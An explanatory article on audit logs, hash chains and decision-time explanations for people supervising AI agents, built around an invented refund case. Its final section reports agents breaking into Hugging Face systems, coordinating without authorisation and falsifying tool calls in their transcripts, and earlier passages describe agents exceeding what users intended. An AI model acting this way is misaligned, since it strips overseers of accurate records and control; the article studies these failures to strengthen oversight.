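# Audit logs and decision-time explanations for operators of AI systems

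## What are an audit log and a decision-time explanation?

An audit log is a record of events involving an AI system, which the surrounding software writes automatically and an organisation keeps so that others can later establish what happened. A decision-time explanation is information given to a person about a pending decision and the reasons for it, while there is still time to change the decision. Both can concern the same event, such as a payment to a customer, and draw on the same data. They differ mainly in when people read them and what those readers can then do.

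The distinction matters more as people watch AI systems less closely. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) explain that a person who works alongside an AI assistant sees and checks its outputs, and can later reconstruct a decision from memory. When a system starts on an automatic trigger and finishes within seconds, nobody is watching, so people have only what the software recorded. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the "reduced-supervision paradox": such systems are useful because nobody has to watch each step, and for the same reason people come to depend on the mechanisms that replace that supervision.

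### Agents, tool calls and runs

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text. The model's text can't carry out an action by itself, so the surrounding software picks out requests written in an agreed format, such as a request to look up a customer's order. It carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next one. A tool call is one such request together with its execution. A run is the whole sequence, from when the agent receives its task until it finishes or someone stops it. Shi and DiFranzo call the surrounding software the harness, and they stress that the harness, rather than the model, determines which tools are available, whether a command executes and what evidence remains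 afterwards.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a is the action it takes, and o is what it then observes. Success or failure depends on the whole trajectory, because an early mistake can go unnoticed through many correct steps. An accurate explanation of the last step alone could therefore miss the error.

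In an invented example, an online retailer uses an agent to handle returns. A customer has returned a pair of opened headphones that cost 84 euros. The agent is about to refund the full price under an outdated policy. The current policy refunds only half the price of opened goods, or 42 euros. By the time the agent submits the payment, the log contains 60 events. The retailer then has ten minutes to recall the payment.

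### Four readers and their questions

The operator is the person who supervises an AI system while it runs and has the authority to approve, change or stop its decisions. In the refund case, the operator might be a customer service team leader. The operator has limited time to decide whether to stop a decision. This time, called the intervention window, starts when the decision becomes visible to the operator and ends when it can no longer be undone. If the refund appears on the team leader's screen as soon as the agent submits it, the window is ten minutes. A three-minute delay shortens it to seven.

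Other people also have questions about the refund, but those can be answered later. An auditor asks whether the retailer followed its own policy and who had the authority to pay. A developer asks why the agent found the old policy and whether it will happen again. The customer asks why the refund is 42 or 84 euros and how to object. In a similar list by Shi and DiFranzo, developers need detailed trajectories and error reports, operators need current signs of risk, and auditors need policy versions, permissions and recorded decisions. An affected outsider may need only the action that concerned them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have the action corrected.

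Before AI agents were common, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody can call a machine-learning system interpretable without saying for whom. Two of the six roles they distinguished are relevant to the word "operator". Their operator enters data and receives the output, while their "executor" makes the decision. In their loan example, the lender's customer-facing staff are operators, and the senior employees who set the rules for decisions are executors. The supervisor of an AI agent has both roles, because they receive the information and have to act on it.

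Such schemes can easily omit the operator's question, as a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE shows. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes the standard's separate transparency scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Investigators get a time-stamped data log at level two and, at level four, a log that also includes the reasons for high-level decisions. For users of robots, level three requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level four requires one that answers "what would you do if…?". The first function explains a past action and the second a hypothetical one, so neither covers a pending action, the only kind an operator can still stop.

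### The records and their names

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". Its *audit trail* entry adds the purpose, which is that the record must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from beginning to end. For AI agents, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) proposes a system that logs every prompt, retrieval, tool call, model call, human decision, report and refusal of access, and lets nobody overwrite an earlier entry. A single entry may contain just a time, a session, the name of the action and a phase, such as "before" or "error", as in the sample code in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026).

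An audit log can grow very large even when each entry is short. Long before AI agents, the University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million records of access to patient files in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). People search a log of that size when they already have a question, rather than reading it from top to bottom.

Some writers reserve the word "audit" for something stricter than a log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats logging as a stream of events for people who fix faults, and audit as structured evidence, with one record per decision, for people who judge a case. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) attaches rules on retention, access and integrity to an audit record. These requirements make a record more trustworthy later but don't get it to the operator any sooner,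 so for the operator's purposes "audit log" can cover both logs and audit records.

A trace is the step-by-step account of a run that an interface shows to a reader. It often looks like a tidied log, with the model's comments between the tool calls. Those comments are self-reports, which are a system's own accounts of its plan, reasoning or work. They can disagree with what the surrounding software recorded, so Chaduvula and colleagues recommend that developers link each stated intention to the tool call and result that followed it.

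A structured reasoning record has fixed fields and is written when the agent makes a decision. It states the action, its purpose, the evidence, the assumptions and the agent's confidence. Vispute and Kadam use an example to show why a log alone cannot replace this record. An agent investigating a database failure checks the "listener", the component that accepts connections. In one run it does so because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in another because a code in the error message points to the listener. The tool calls and their results are identical in both runs, so a reader who has only these cannot tell which reason the agent had. The model's own text may not mention the reason, and when it does, the form varies. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) requires an explanation to record the reasoning as it occurred, so a summary written afterwards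 does not qualify.

The decision-time explanation may be the displayed part of such a record, with the software storing all the fields and showing the operator only the few that bear on the pending decision. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a bundle of this kind, the "Minimal Explanation Packet", which joins an explanation to the evidence it refers to and the results of checks on it. Shi and DiFranzo want a separate view for each kind of reader, with the same action identifier on every view so that a later explanation stays tied to the event. Even a good view does not guarantee understanding. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the explanation, the information a system provides, from the interpretation, the understanding a reader gains from it.

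### The same refund in a log and in an explanation

Here are six of the 60 events in the invented refund case, as an operator might see them at two minutes past two:

```
#12  14:01:22  R-318  order.get       after   order=7731 paid=84.00 opened=yes
#23  14:01:31  R-318  policy.search   after   query="refund opened goods" hits=2
#24  14:01:32  R-318  policy.read     after   doc=refund-policy version=6
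#41  14:01:48  R-318  refund.compute  after   rate=1.00 amount=84.00
#59  14:02:09  R-318  payment.submit  before  order=7731 amount=84.00
#60  14:02:10  R-318  payment.submit  after   status=pending recall_until=14:12:10
```

A decision-time explanation of the same payment could read:

> The agent is about to refund 84 euros for order 7731, a pair of opened headphones. It relied on version 6 of the refund policy, which allows full refunds for opened goods, but it did not check whether that version is still in force. You can recall the payment until 14:12:10.

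The operator can use the log to trace the 84 euros from event 60 back to the policy document in event 24. Every fact in those lines is correct, but no line marks version 6 as out of date, because the software recorded only that it had read the document successfully. To find the mistake, the operator must pick out one event among 60, think to ask which version applies, and look it up before 14:12:10.

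The explanation shows the operator that question immediately. The operator can answer it by checking the policy archive, then recall the payment and have the agent pay 42 euros. Shi and DiFranzo call for this kind of detail in retail work. Before a refund, the screen should show the exact items, the amount and the restrictions that apply, because "shall I proceed?" alone may leave out too much. Operators also need wording they can understand. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) contrasts a plain description of a proposed email, with its recipient and subject line, with the line of program code that would send it. A compliance officer can judge the proposed email from the description but would understand little of the code.

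The explanation is short, so it leaves out details the operator may need. If the operator suspects that the customer has already had a refund for the same headphones, the three sentences won't help, but the log might. The explanation can also be wrong if its source is wrong. If the agent had stated that version 6 was the current policy, the explanation would have read just as smoothly, and the operator would probably have let the payment go through.

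### How the two differ

| | Audit log | Decision-time explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Mostly auditors, developers and investigators | The operator |
| Time of reading | Usually after the run, sometimes months later | Within the intervention window |
| Length | Every event the software recorded, 60 in the refund case | A few sentences about one decision |
| Author | The surrounding software | Often the model, sometimes software that fills in a template |
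| Purpose | To establish what happened and who answers for it | To let the operator approve, change or stop the decision |

An operator can sometimes read an audit log in time to stop an action, so the time of reading separates the two less cleanly than the table suggests. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) states that audit logs provide no prevention, which holds for actions that take effect immediately. In its example, the deletion of backups, the data is gone by the time the alert reaches an operator. In the refund case, the log contains the pending payment ten minutes before it becomes final, and an operator who happened to look at the right line could act on it. The log is still a poor tool here because that line takes effort to find and interpret.

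Authorship is also a matter of degree. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of the IEEE standard debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need information in context. Context makes information easier to use, but the system then has to interpret its own behaviour, which may introduce bias or error. A designer can limit this risk by having software fill in what it can from recorded data. In the refund explanation, that could include the amount, the policy version and the recall deadline. The model might then have to state only what the agent relied on and what it left unchecked.

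One system can produce both kinds of information. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that reviews a person's smartphone reminders and decides which to add, change, keep or remove. After every run, it saves a log of the data it examined, each decision and the reasoning behind it. One of the researchers tried it on their own data, so the trial shows only that the arrangement can work. The agent changes the reminders without anyone's involvement, and its reasons are saved for later review. To turn those reasons into decision-time explanations, a developer would have to show them to the user before a change takes effect and let the user refuse it.

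The choice therefore concerns what the operator sees and when. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, while only 6 clearly placed a pause or check before a consequential action. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not representative, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Still, the gap suggests that designers have given more public attention to keeping records than to when someone could use them.

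The log can also record what the operator saw. TechTarget, a trade publication, lists this as something a "decision trail" should preserve, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires the record of a human approval to include the information presented, the approver's identity and authority, the decision and its time. In the refund case, this would add a sixty-first event recording the three sentences on the team leader's screen and what the team leader did after reading them.

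## What does an operator need to know in order to intervene?

To stop a wrong decision, an operator must be able to affect it and must know enough to see that they should. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists both among four conditions for effective oversight. "Causal power" means that the operator's action makes a real difference to the system or its effects, so an operator whose only control is a broken stop button lacks it. "Epistemic access" means sufficient knowledge of the situation. The other two conditions are self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and the intention to reduce the risk.

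Epistemic access requires the operator to understand what the system is doing and what could go wrong, as well as which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. In the refund case, the team leader needs to know that version 6 of the policy may be out of date and that they can still recall the payment, but not how the agent ranks its search results.

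The team leader must also know what will happen if they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate", where the system cannot go ahead without a person's approval, from a "switch", where it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. The refund has a switch, so the customer gets 84 euros if the team leader is away. If the retailer had required approval before the agent submitted the payment, the customer would have had to wait for the team leader to return before getting any refund.

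### Interventions and the information they require

An operator may have up to seven ways to respond to a decision. The information needed for each one depends on the mistake the operator could make without that information.

| Intervention | What the operator must know | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Exactly what will happen, and enough evidence that it is right | The customer will get 84 euros, and the policy behind that amount is in force |
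| Reject | A reason to doubt the decision | The agent did not check whether version 6 is still in force |
| Edit | A reason to doubt it, and a better alternative | The current policy gives 42 euros |
| Ask | What is missing, and who can supply it in time | Which version applies today? |
| Pause | That something may be wrong, and what the pause will stop | Pausing the agent does not extend the recall deadline |
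| Take over | What is finished, what is pending and how to do the rest | A payment of 84 euros is already pending |
| Undo | Whether and how the action can be reversed, until when, and with what side effects | A recall works until 14:12:10 |

The team leader would reject this refund by undoing its submission, so both of those rows apply. Rejecting takes less knowledge than editing, because the team leader can recall the payment without knowing the right amount. If the refund turns out to be correct, the customer gets the money a little later.

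Approval requires the most evidence, because the operator has to be reasonably sure that the decision contains no serious errors, whereas finding one is enough to reject it. The request must also describe the action precisely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners respond when agents ask for permission. One interviewee approved a request expecting one action, but the agent did something different. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to one project, and it changed other projects too. The second agent stayed within its permissions but did more than the user wanted. Similarly, a retailer might let its agent pay refunds of up to 100 euros, but a refund of 84 euros could still be the wrong amount.

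A rejection can also be ambiguous. When a user denies an agent permission for one action, the agent may look for another way to complete the task. One of the practitioners refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and he could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit he had set. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools let users choose between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach. If the team leader rejects only the payment, the agent might submit another 84 euros under the same policy. To prevent this, the team leader has to rule out version 6 as well.

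To correct part of a run, an operator needs to know where the error entered. In Yan, Lei and colleagues' *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of coding agents said that letting a run continue could spread a mistake, while restarting it threw away sound work, so they preferred to correct the step that had gone wrong. In the refund case, the operator would keep the order details from event 12 and go back to the policy search at event 23. However, developers interviewed for Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found it unreliable to redirect an agent during a run, and one had to stop the agent, change the instructions and start again.

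An operator who takes over from an agent needs to know exactly what work is unfinished. A team leader who manually pays a customer the 42 euros they are due, without noticing the pending payment, would send the customer 126 euros in total. Pausing the agent carries a similar risk, because the payment service's countdown continues while the agent is paused.

### The timing condition

Knowing what to do helps only if the operator can still do it. Baum and Laux count an intervention as part of live supervision if it can occur before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A weekly review of decisions that the organisation has not yet released would meet this test, but a daily review of completed payments would not. For the operator, the condition is:

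t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < W

W is the intervention window, which includes any time that passes before the operator notices the decision. The following figures for the refund are illustrative and assume that the team leader takes 15 seconds to read one log event and one minute to read a short record of the decision.

| Step | Full log | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the pending payment | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
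| Understand it | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decide, after checking the policy archive | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Recall the payment | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |

Reading all 60 events at 15 seconds each takes 15 minutes, longer than the ten-minute window. If the team leader started with the payment and read backwards, they would reach event 24, where the agent read version 6, after 37 events and nine and a quarter minutes. Even if they had noticed the payment immediately, they would have only 45 seconds left to check the archive and recall the payment. Searching for "policy" would be much faster, but the team leader would have to suspect the policy first.

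With the short record, the operator's response fits in the available time with three minutes to spare. It would no longer fit if the payment were displayed three minutes late. Cutting the reading time further could save at most one minute, so the retailer would gain more from an alert that helped the operator notice sooner, or from a link to the current policy. An operator with several pending decisions must also divide the available minutes among them.

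The condition works differently at a gate, where the payment cannot leave without approval. The team leader can take 21 minutes and still be able to stop the payment, but the delay takes up staff time and tries the customer's patience.

### Situation awareness and agent transparency

How long an operator needs to understand a situation depends on what they have to grasp about it. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on pilots, described three levels of "situation awareness": perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

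In the refund case, the team leader perceives that the agent used version 6 and submitted 84 euros. They comprehend the situation when they realise that a newer policy applies, so the payment is 42 euros too high. They project what will happen when they see that the overpayment will become final at 14:12:10 unless somebody recalls it. A log mostly supplies information for perception, so the operator must work out the other two levels under time pressure.

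Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory applied these levels to the information an agent provides. Their 2014 model, "situation awareness-based agent transparency", also has three levels:

1. What the agent is doing now, including its goal and plan.
2. Why it is doing it, including the constraints it has considered.
3. What outcome it expects, and how uncertain that outcome is.

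The refund explanation in the previous section covers the first two levels, since it gives the amount and the policy the agent relied on. It covers the third only in part. The team leader can see from the recall deadline when the payment becomes final, and the missing policy check is a source of uncertainty, but the explanation doesn't connect the two. A fuller version could state that the customer will keep the 84 euros after 14:12:10 and that this amount may be too high if version 6 has lapsed.

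The model organises information from the agent's point of view, which creates two problems for an operator. First, if the agent wrongly treats version 6 as current, the error carries through its reasons, forecast and stated uncertainty, and all three may look consistent. Second, the levels leave out the operator's options, which Sterz and colleagues include in epistemic access. A display could therefore describe the agent's plan in full without showing the team leader that a recall is possible. Experiments can test whether displays built on the model lead people to better decisions.

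### Why people who only monitor lose track

A person who does a task by hand learns its current state along the way. An employee who looks up the refund policy will probably see its date, while a supervisor who watches an agent look it up has to look for the date separately. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) connects this problem to older research on automation. Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" describe how people who hand over routine work become supervisors and lose the practice they need when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people check reliable automation less, and that highly automated systems can leave people "out of the loop", where they understand less about the system's state and are less able to intervene.

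Supervisors of current agents often spend part of a run not monitoring at all. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's classic account of supervisory control of systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which a supervisor plans, instructs the system, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw their workflow. The developers distinguished monitoring from waiting, when they turned to other agents or unrelated activities. They also treated reviewing finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan counted it as part of monitoring. If a problem arises while an operator is waiting, most of the time available to intervene can pass before the operator notices it.

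Dissanayake and colleagues tested what happens when nothing prompts people to pay closer attention. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The instructions warned that the available checks covered only basic functionality, and some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that passed them. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood a decision.

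Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes the repair, so it doesn't measure understanding alone, and a programming task differs from a refund. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that an operator who has read a one-minute record has had enough time to judge it.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six participants, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

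### What people read and skip in practice

People who supervise software agents focus on the plan and the result and read much less of the steps in between. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for their agents, drafted plans with them and reviewed the finished code. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

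The researchers suggest that the developers skipped live monitoring because they had divided their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Reading the agents' reasoning also had limited value. One developer estimated that 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something but sounded just as confident as when it was right. Some developers still checked the results closely. One approved every line of code because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked.

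*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in four software engineers. Each used an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files, then answered questions about the interaction. Three read the plan and the preceding conversation closely, but their attention fell once the agent began to produce large amounts of text. Two looked around the room, and a third made the remark that gave the paper its title. Afterwards they mainly checked whether the Excel file was right. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people and one task cannot show how common this is, but the researchers could compare what the engineers remembered with what the agent had produced.

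Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. In addition, 31.8% said they checked which file the request named and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title.

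The content of a request affected how closely people read it. More than three-quarters of respondents took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time as requests were repeated. Of the respondents, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work read nothing and only tested the result.

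The survey answers suggest more live supervision than Dhanorkar and colleagues found. 69.2% of survey respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 67.0% said they checked reasoning, logs or the sequence of actions. The survey does not show how often they did so, and people may overstate their own care. Understanding is also hard to self-report. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of agents as partial or absent, while 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. Catalan and colleagues' observations give some reason to prefer the lower estimate of understanding.

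Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use to review finished work. They treat the agent's plan as a guide to what it actually did, accept passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd and trust the agent in areas they don't know well. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations to more information than anyone can read. Each could fail in the refund case:

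- A plan to "look up the refund policy and pay the customer" would be correct.
- A test that the refund does not exceed the purchase price would pass.
- A quick look at the payment would show a plausible amount for the right order.
- A new team leader might trust the agent because they don't know the policy.

An operator who uses any of these shortcuts would catch the error more easily if the version number and a note that its check is missing appeared next to the amount.

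Habits that suit software development may also be unsafe elsewhere. Developers can often review code before anyone uses it and restore an earlier version afterwards. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and version control for this reason. Checking at the end is reasonable when the result can still be reversed. A team leader who reviewed refunds at the end of each day would find the 84 euros hours after the recall deadline.

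## What can an audit log answer, and is a lawful log enough for human oversight?

After the recall deadline, the log can still help the team leader find out why the agent paid 84 euros. People can answer a question from a log only if the software stored the facts needed to settle it.

### What logging systems store

An event log contains one entry for each event the software detected. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a person's own computer. Each entry has a sequence number, a time, the actor, the type of action (observing, creating, changing or executing), its target and its content. The six lines from the refund run are a similar log, but they leave out most of what the agent read and wrote.

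An execution trace also preserves that content. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls a run a path and reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. In the refund case, the trace would include the text of version 6 of the policy and whatever the model wrote about the policy, so a developer could check whether the agent had misread it.

A state checkpoint is a copy of the agent's working state at one moment, such as the conversation so far and the files it has open. Developers use checkpoints to resume a failed run, or to go back and try a different step. A checkpoint taken just before event 23 would let a developer repeat the policy search with the old version removed, but it would not show how the agent reached that state. If a file changed twice between two checkpoints, neither contains the version in between. No one can reliably recover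 the agent's reasons from stored state, even by running the agent again, because it may take a different path on the same task.

People can also alter any of these records. A hash-chained log is an event log with extra values that let an auditor detect such changes.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same value, a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

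hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. For the refund log, the calculation runs as follows:

```
h23 = H(h22 + event 23)
h24 = H(h23 + "policy.read ... version=6")
h25 = H(h24 + event 25)
...
h60 = H(h59 + event 60)
```

Suppose an employee wants to hide the mistake and changes the version number in event 24. The entry no longer matches h24. The employee can calculate a new h24, but then every hash from h25 to h60 is wrong. An employee with full access to the log could recalculate all 37 hashes and leave a chain with no visible break. The retailer therefore needs a copy of h60 somewhere the employee can't reach. An auditor who recalculates the chain and gets a different final value knows that somebody changed the log. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has cut entries off the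 end.

Zhang's program has the same weakness. It prevents agents from changing past entries, but a person with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the hashes. Zhang leaves protecting against this to future work with special hardware and outside copies.

PunkGo arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. To confirm that event 24 belongs to the log, an auditor needs the entry and six other hashes, one for each level of the tree, whereas a chain would require recalculating every hash from event 24 to event 60. For a log of 10,000 entries, Zhang measured a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. The program handled a typical action in less than 1.3 milliseconds, so processing time is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

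An unbroken chain shows that event 24 has read "version=6" since the software wrote it. It does not show whether version 6 was the current policy, whether the software recorded the right number, or whether the agent ran another search that the software missed. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, distinguishes the integrity of a record from its "answerability" and argues that organisations often have the first without the second.

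### What a record must contain to settle a question

Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record answers such a question if some procedure can take the record and return the correct answer in every case the question covers. He writes the questions in a general form: did an event of type X, in legal category C, stand in relation R to an event of type Y? His criterion is that the record must then contain two things:

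1. A typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category.
2. The relation that the answer depends on, such as where information came from, who had authority, or whether a rule was valid at the time.

Two cases show why. In the first, version 6 is still in force when the agent reads it. In the second, the retailer replaced it a week earlier. The agent behaves the same way in both, so the 60 entries are identical. The agent applied the policy in force in the first case but not in the second. A procedure that checks this using only the log must give the same answer for both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them.

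More entries of the same kind would not help, and Janssen predicts diminishing returns for organisations that merely log more. The retailer would need to record the dates when version 6 was valid. It would also need to record that the agent took the refund rate from that document, because event 41 gives a rate of 1.00 but not its source.

He applies the criterion to four questions. He starts with a plain log that contains only actions, times and whether the system permitted each action.

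| Question | What the plain log leaves out | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation's control? | Whether the data was protected and whether the channel led outside | Labels for the data and the channel |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who could stop the action, and how long they had | The person's authority at that moment and the intervention window |
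| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether restricted information reached someone who should not have it | A link from the source to the message, and labels for both sides |
| Was the agent's authority valid when it acted? | Whether anyone had limited or withdrawn it | The grant, its scope, its dates and any withdrawal |

The refund log partly answers the question about intervention, since event 60 gives the recall deadline, but it doesn't record when the payment appeared on the team leader's screen or whether anyone was on duty. An auditor could not tell whether the team leader ignored the payment or never saw it. The same case can also raise the question about authority. If the retailer had let the agent pay up to 100 euros, and the finance department had lowered that limit to 50 euros at half past one, the log would still show only that the payment service had accepted the payment.

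### Two agents and an information barrier

The barrier question needs more explanation because nobody can answer it by examining one action at a time. Financial firms separate employees who know about confidential deals from those who trade. In Janssen's example, agent A can read a "deal room" of confidential documents, and agent B can send messages to the trading desk. Kaptein and colleagues describe almost the same case, in which an agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side. An invented log of such a case could look like this:

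```
10:02  agent A  deal-room.read      allowed
10:05  agent A  shared-notes.write  allowed
10:09  agent B  shared-notes.read   allowed
10:14  agent B  trading-desk.send   allowed
```

The log contains the same four entries whether Agent B's message repeats a detail of the deal or gives a calculation from public prices. The order of the entries gives an investigator grounds for suspicion, and Janssen accepts that a plain log can provide this. To establish a breach, the investigator would need a record that the message drew on the note and that the note drew on a deal document. The record would also need labels showing that the deal room is restricted and that its contents must not reach the trading desk.

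Even that record would not show that the system met the strictest version of the rule, called noninterference, which requires agent B's messages to be the same whatever the deal room contains. Checking this requires comparing runs that differ only in the confidential documents, but a log covers a single run. Taint tracking is more practical. Software labels restricted data and passes the label on to anything that uses the data, and an auditor can check those labels within one run.

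The software loses labels wherever it can't follow the information. Janssen lists the inside of the model, tools that don't expose their workings, people who copy information between screens, and summaries that drop their sources. Summaries are a serious gap because people often use language models to write them. A firm could mark as restricted everything agent A writes after it opens the deal room, but the software would then flag many harmless notes.

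Kaptein and colleagues want a component outside the agents to check each proposed action before it takes place. The component would compare the action with the steps so far, across all the organisation's agents, and estimate the probability of a violation. If that worked, the firm could hold the message at 10:14 instead of investigating it later. Their paper describes the concept but contains no experiments, so we don't yet know how often the component would be right.

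Janssen presents his criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record may have every label and link and still be incomplete or dishonest. If someone labels a deal document as public, the record of a breach will show no violation. The record may also reach a competent person too late. He excludes fairness, robustness and explainability because they concern a system's general behaviour rather than particular events.

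His argument also depends on the plain log containing little. He concedes that the criterion would be trivial if the records organisations already keep had the necessary labels and links. He planned an experiment with expert panels but had not run it by July 2026. In practice, investigators rarely rely on one log. An auditor with access to the policy archive can look up when version 6 lapsed and supply the missing relation by hand. Two incidents in 2026 indicate how well that works and how long it takes.

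### What records established in two incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes several occasions when its staff saw relevant records before they understood what had happened.

| Date | What staff had | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
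| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | They traced it to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed | They found that the service was compromised, took it offline and preserved its storage |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving identities and access | They traced it to the same type of evaluation, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
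| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among preserved files | They contacted Hugging Face and found that both companies were probably investigating the same incident |

OpenAI made the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and both investigations had found the same OpenAI server name and outside account. In Janssen's terms, people supplied the relation between two sets of events, a week after the intrusion ended.

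The earlier alerts also suggest that a category was missing. By 27 June, responders had found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of those exchanges. The company now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

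Once investigators knew what to look for, they could build a detailed account from the records. Hugging Face's security team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

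From these records, the researchers established that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchanges and about 700 of them in the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to want to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked more than to steal answers. This conclusion about motive rests partly on self-reports, namely the reasoning the models had written in the transcripts.

The records had gaps that matter for anyone who plans to rely on logs:

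- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Completeness.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. By tracing a sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.
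- **False entries.** About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified, so that the command in the record was not the one that ran. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they could not exclude subtler ones.
- **Later changes.** OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive access to the service that held them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

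A hash chain with its latest value stored elsewhere could have settled much of the doubt about whether log entries were changed later. It would not have helped with the falsified tool calls, because the software would have hashed the false entry like any other.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. METR considers its account less certain than one that people could have checked by hand.

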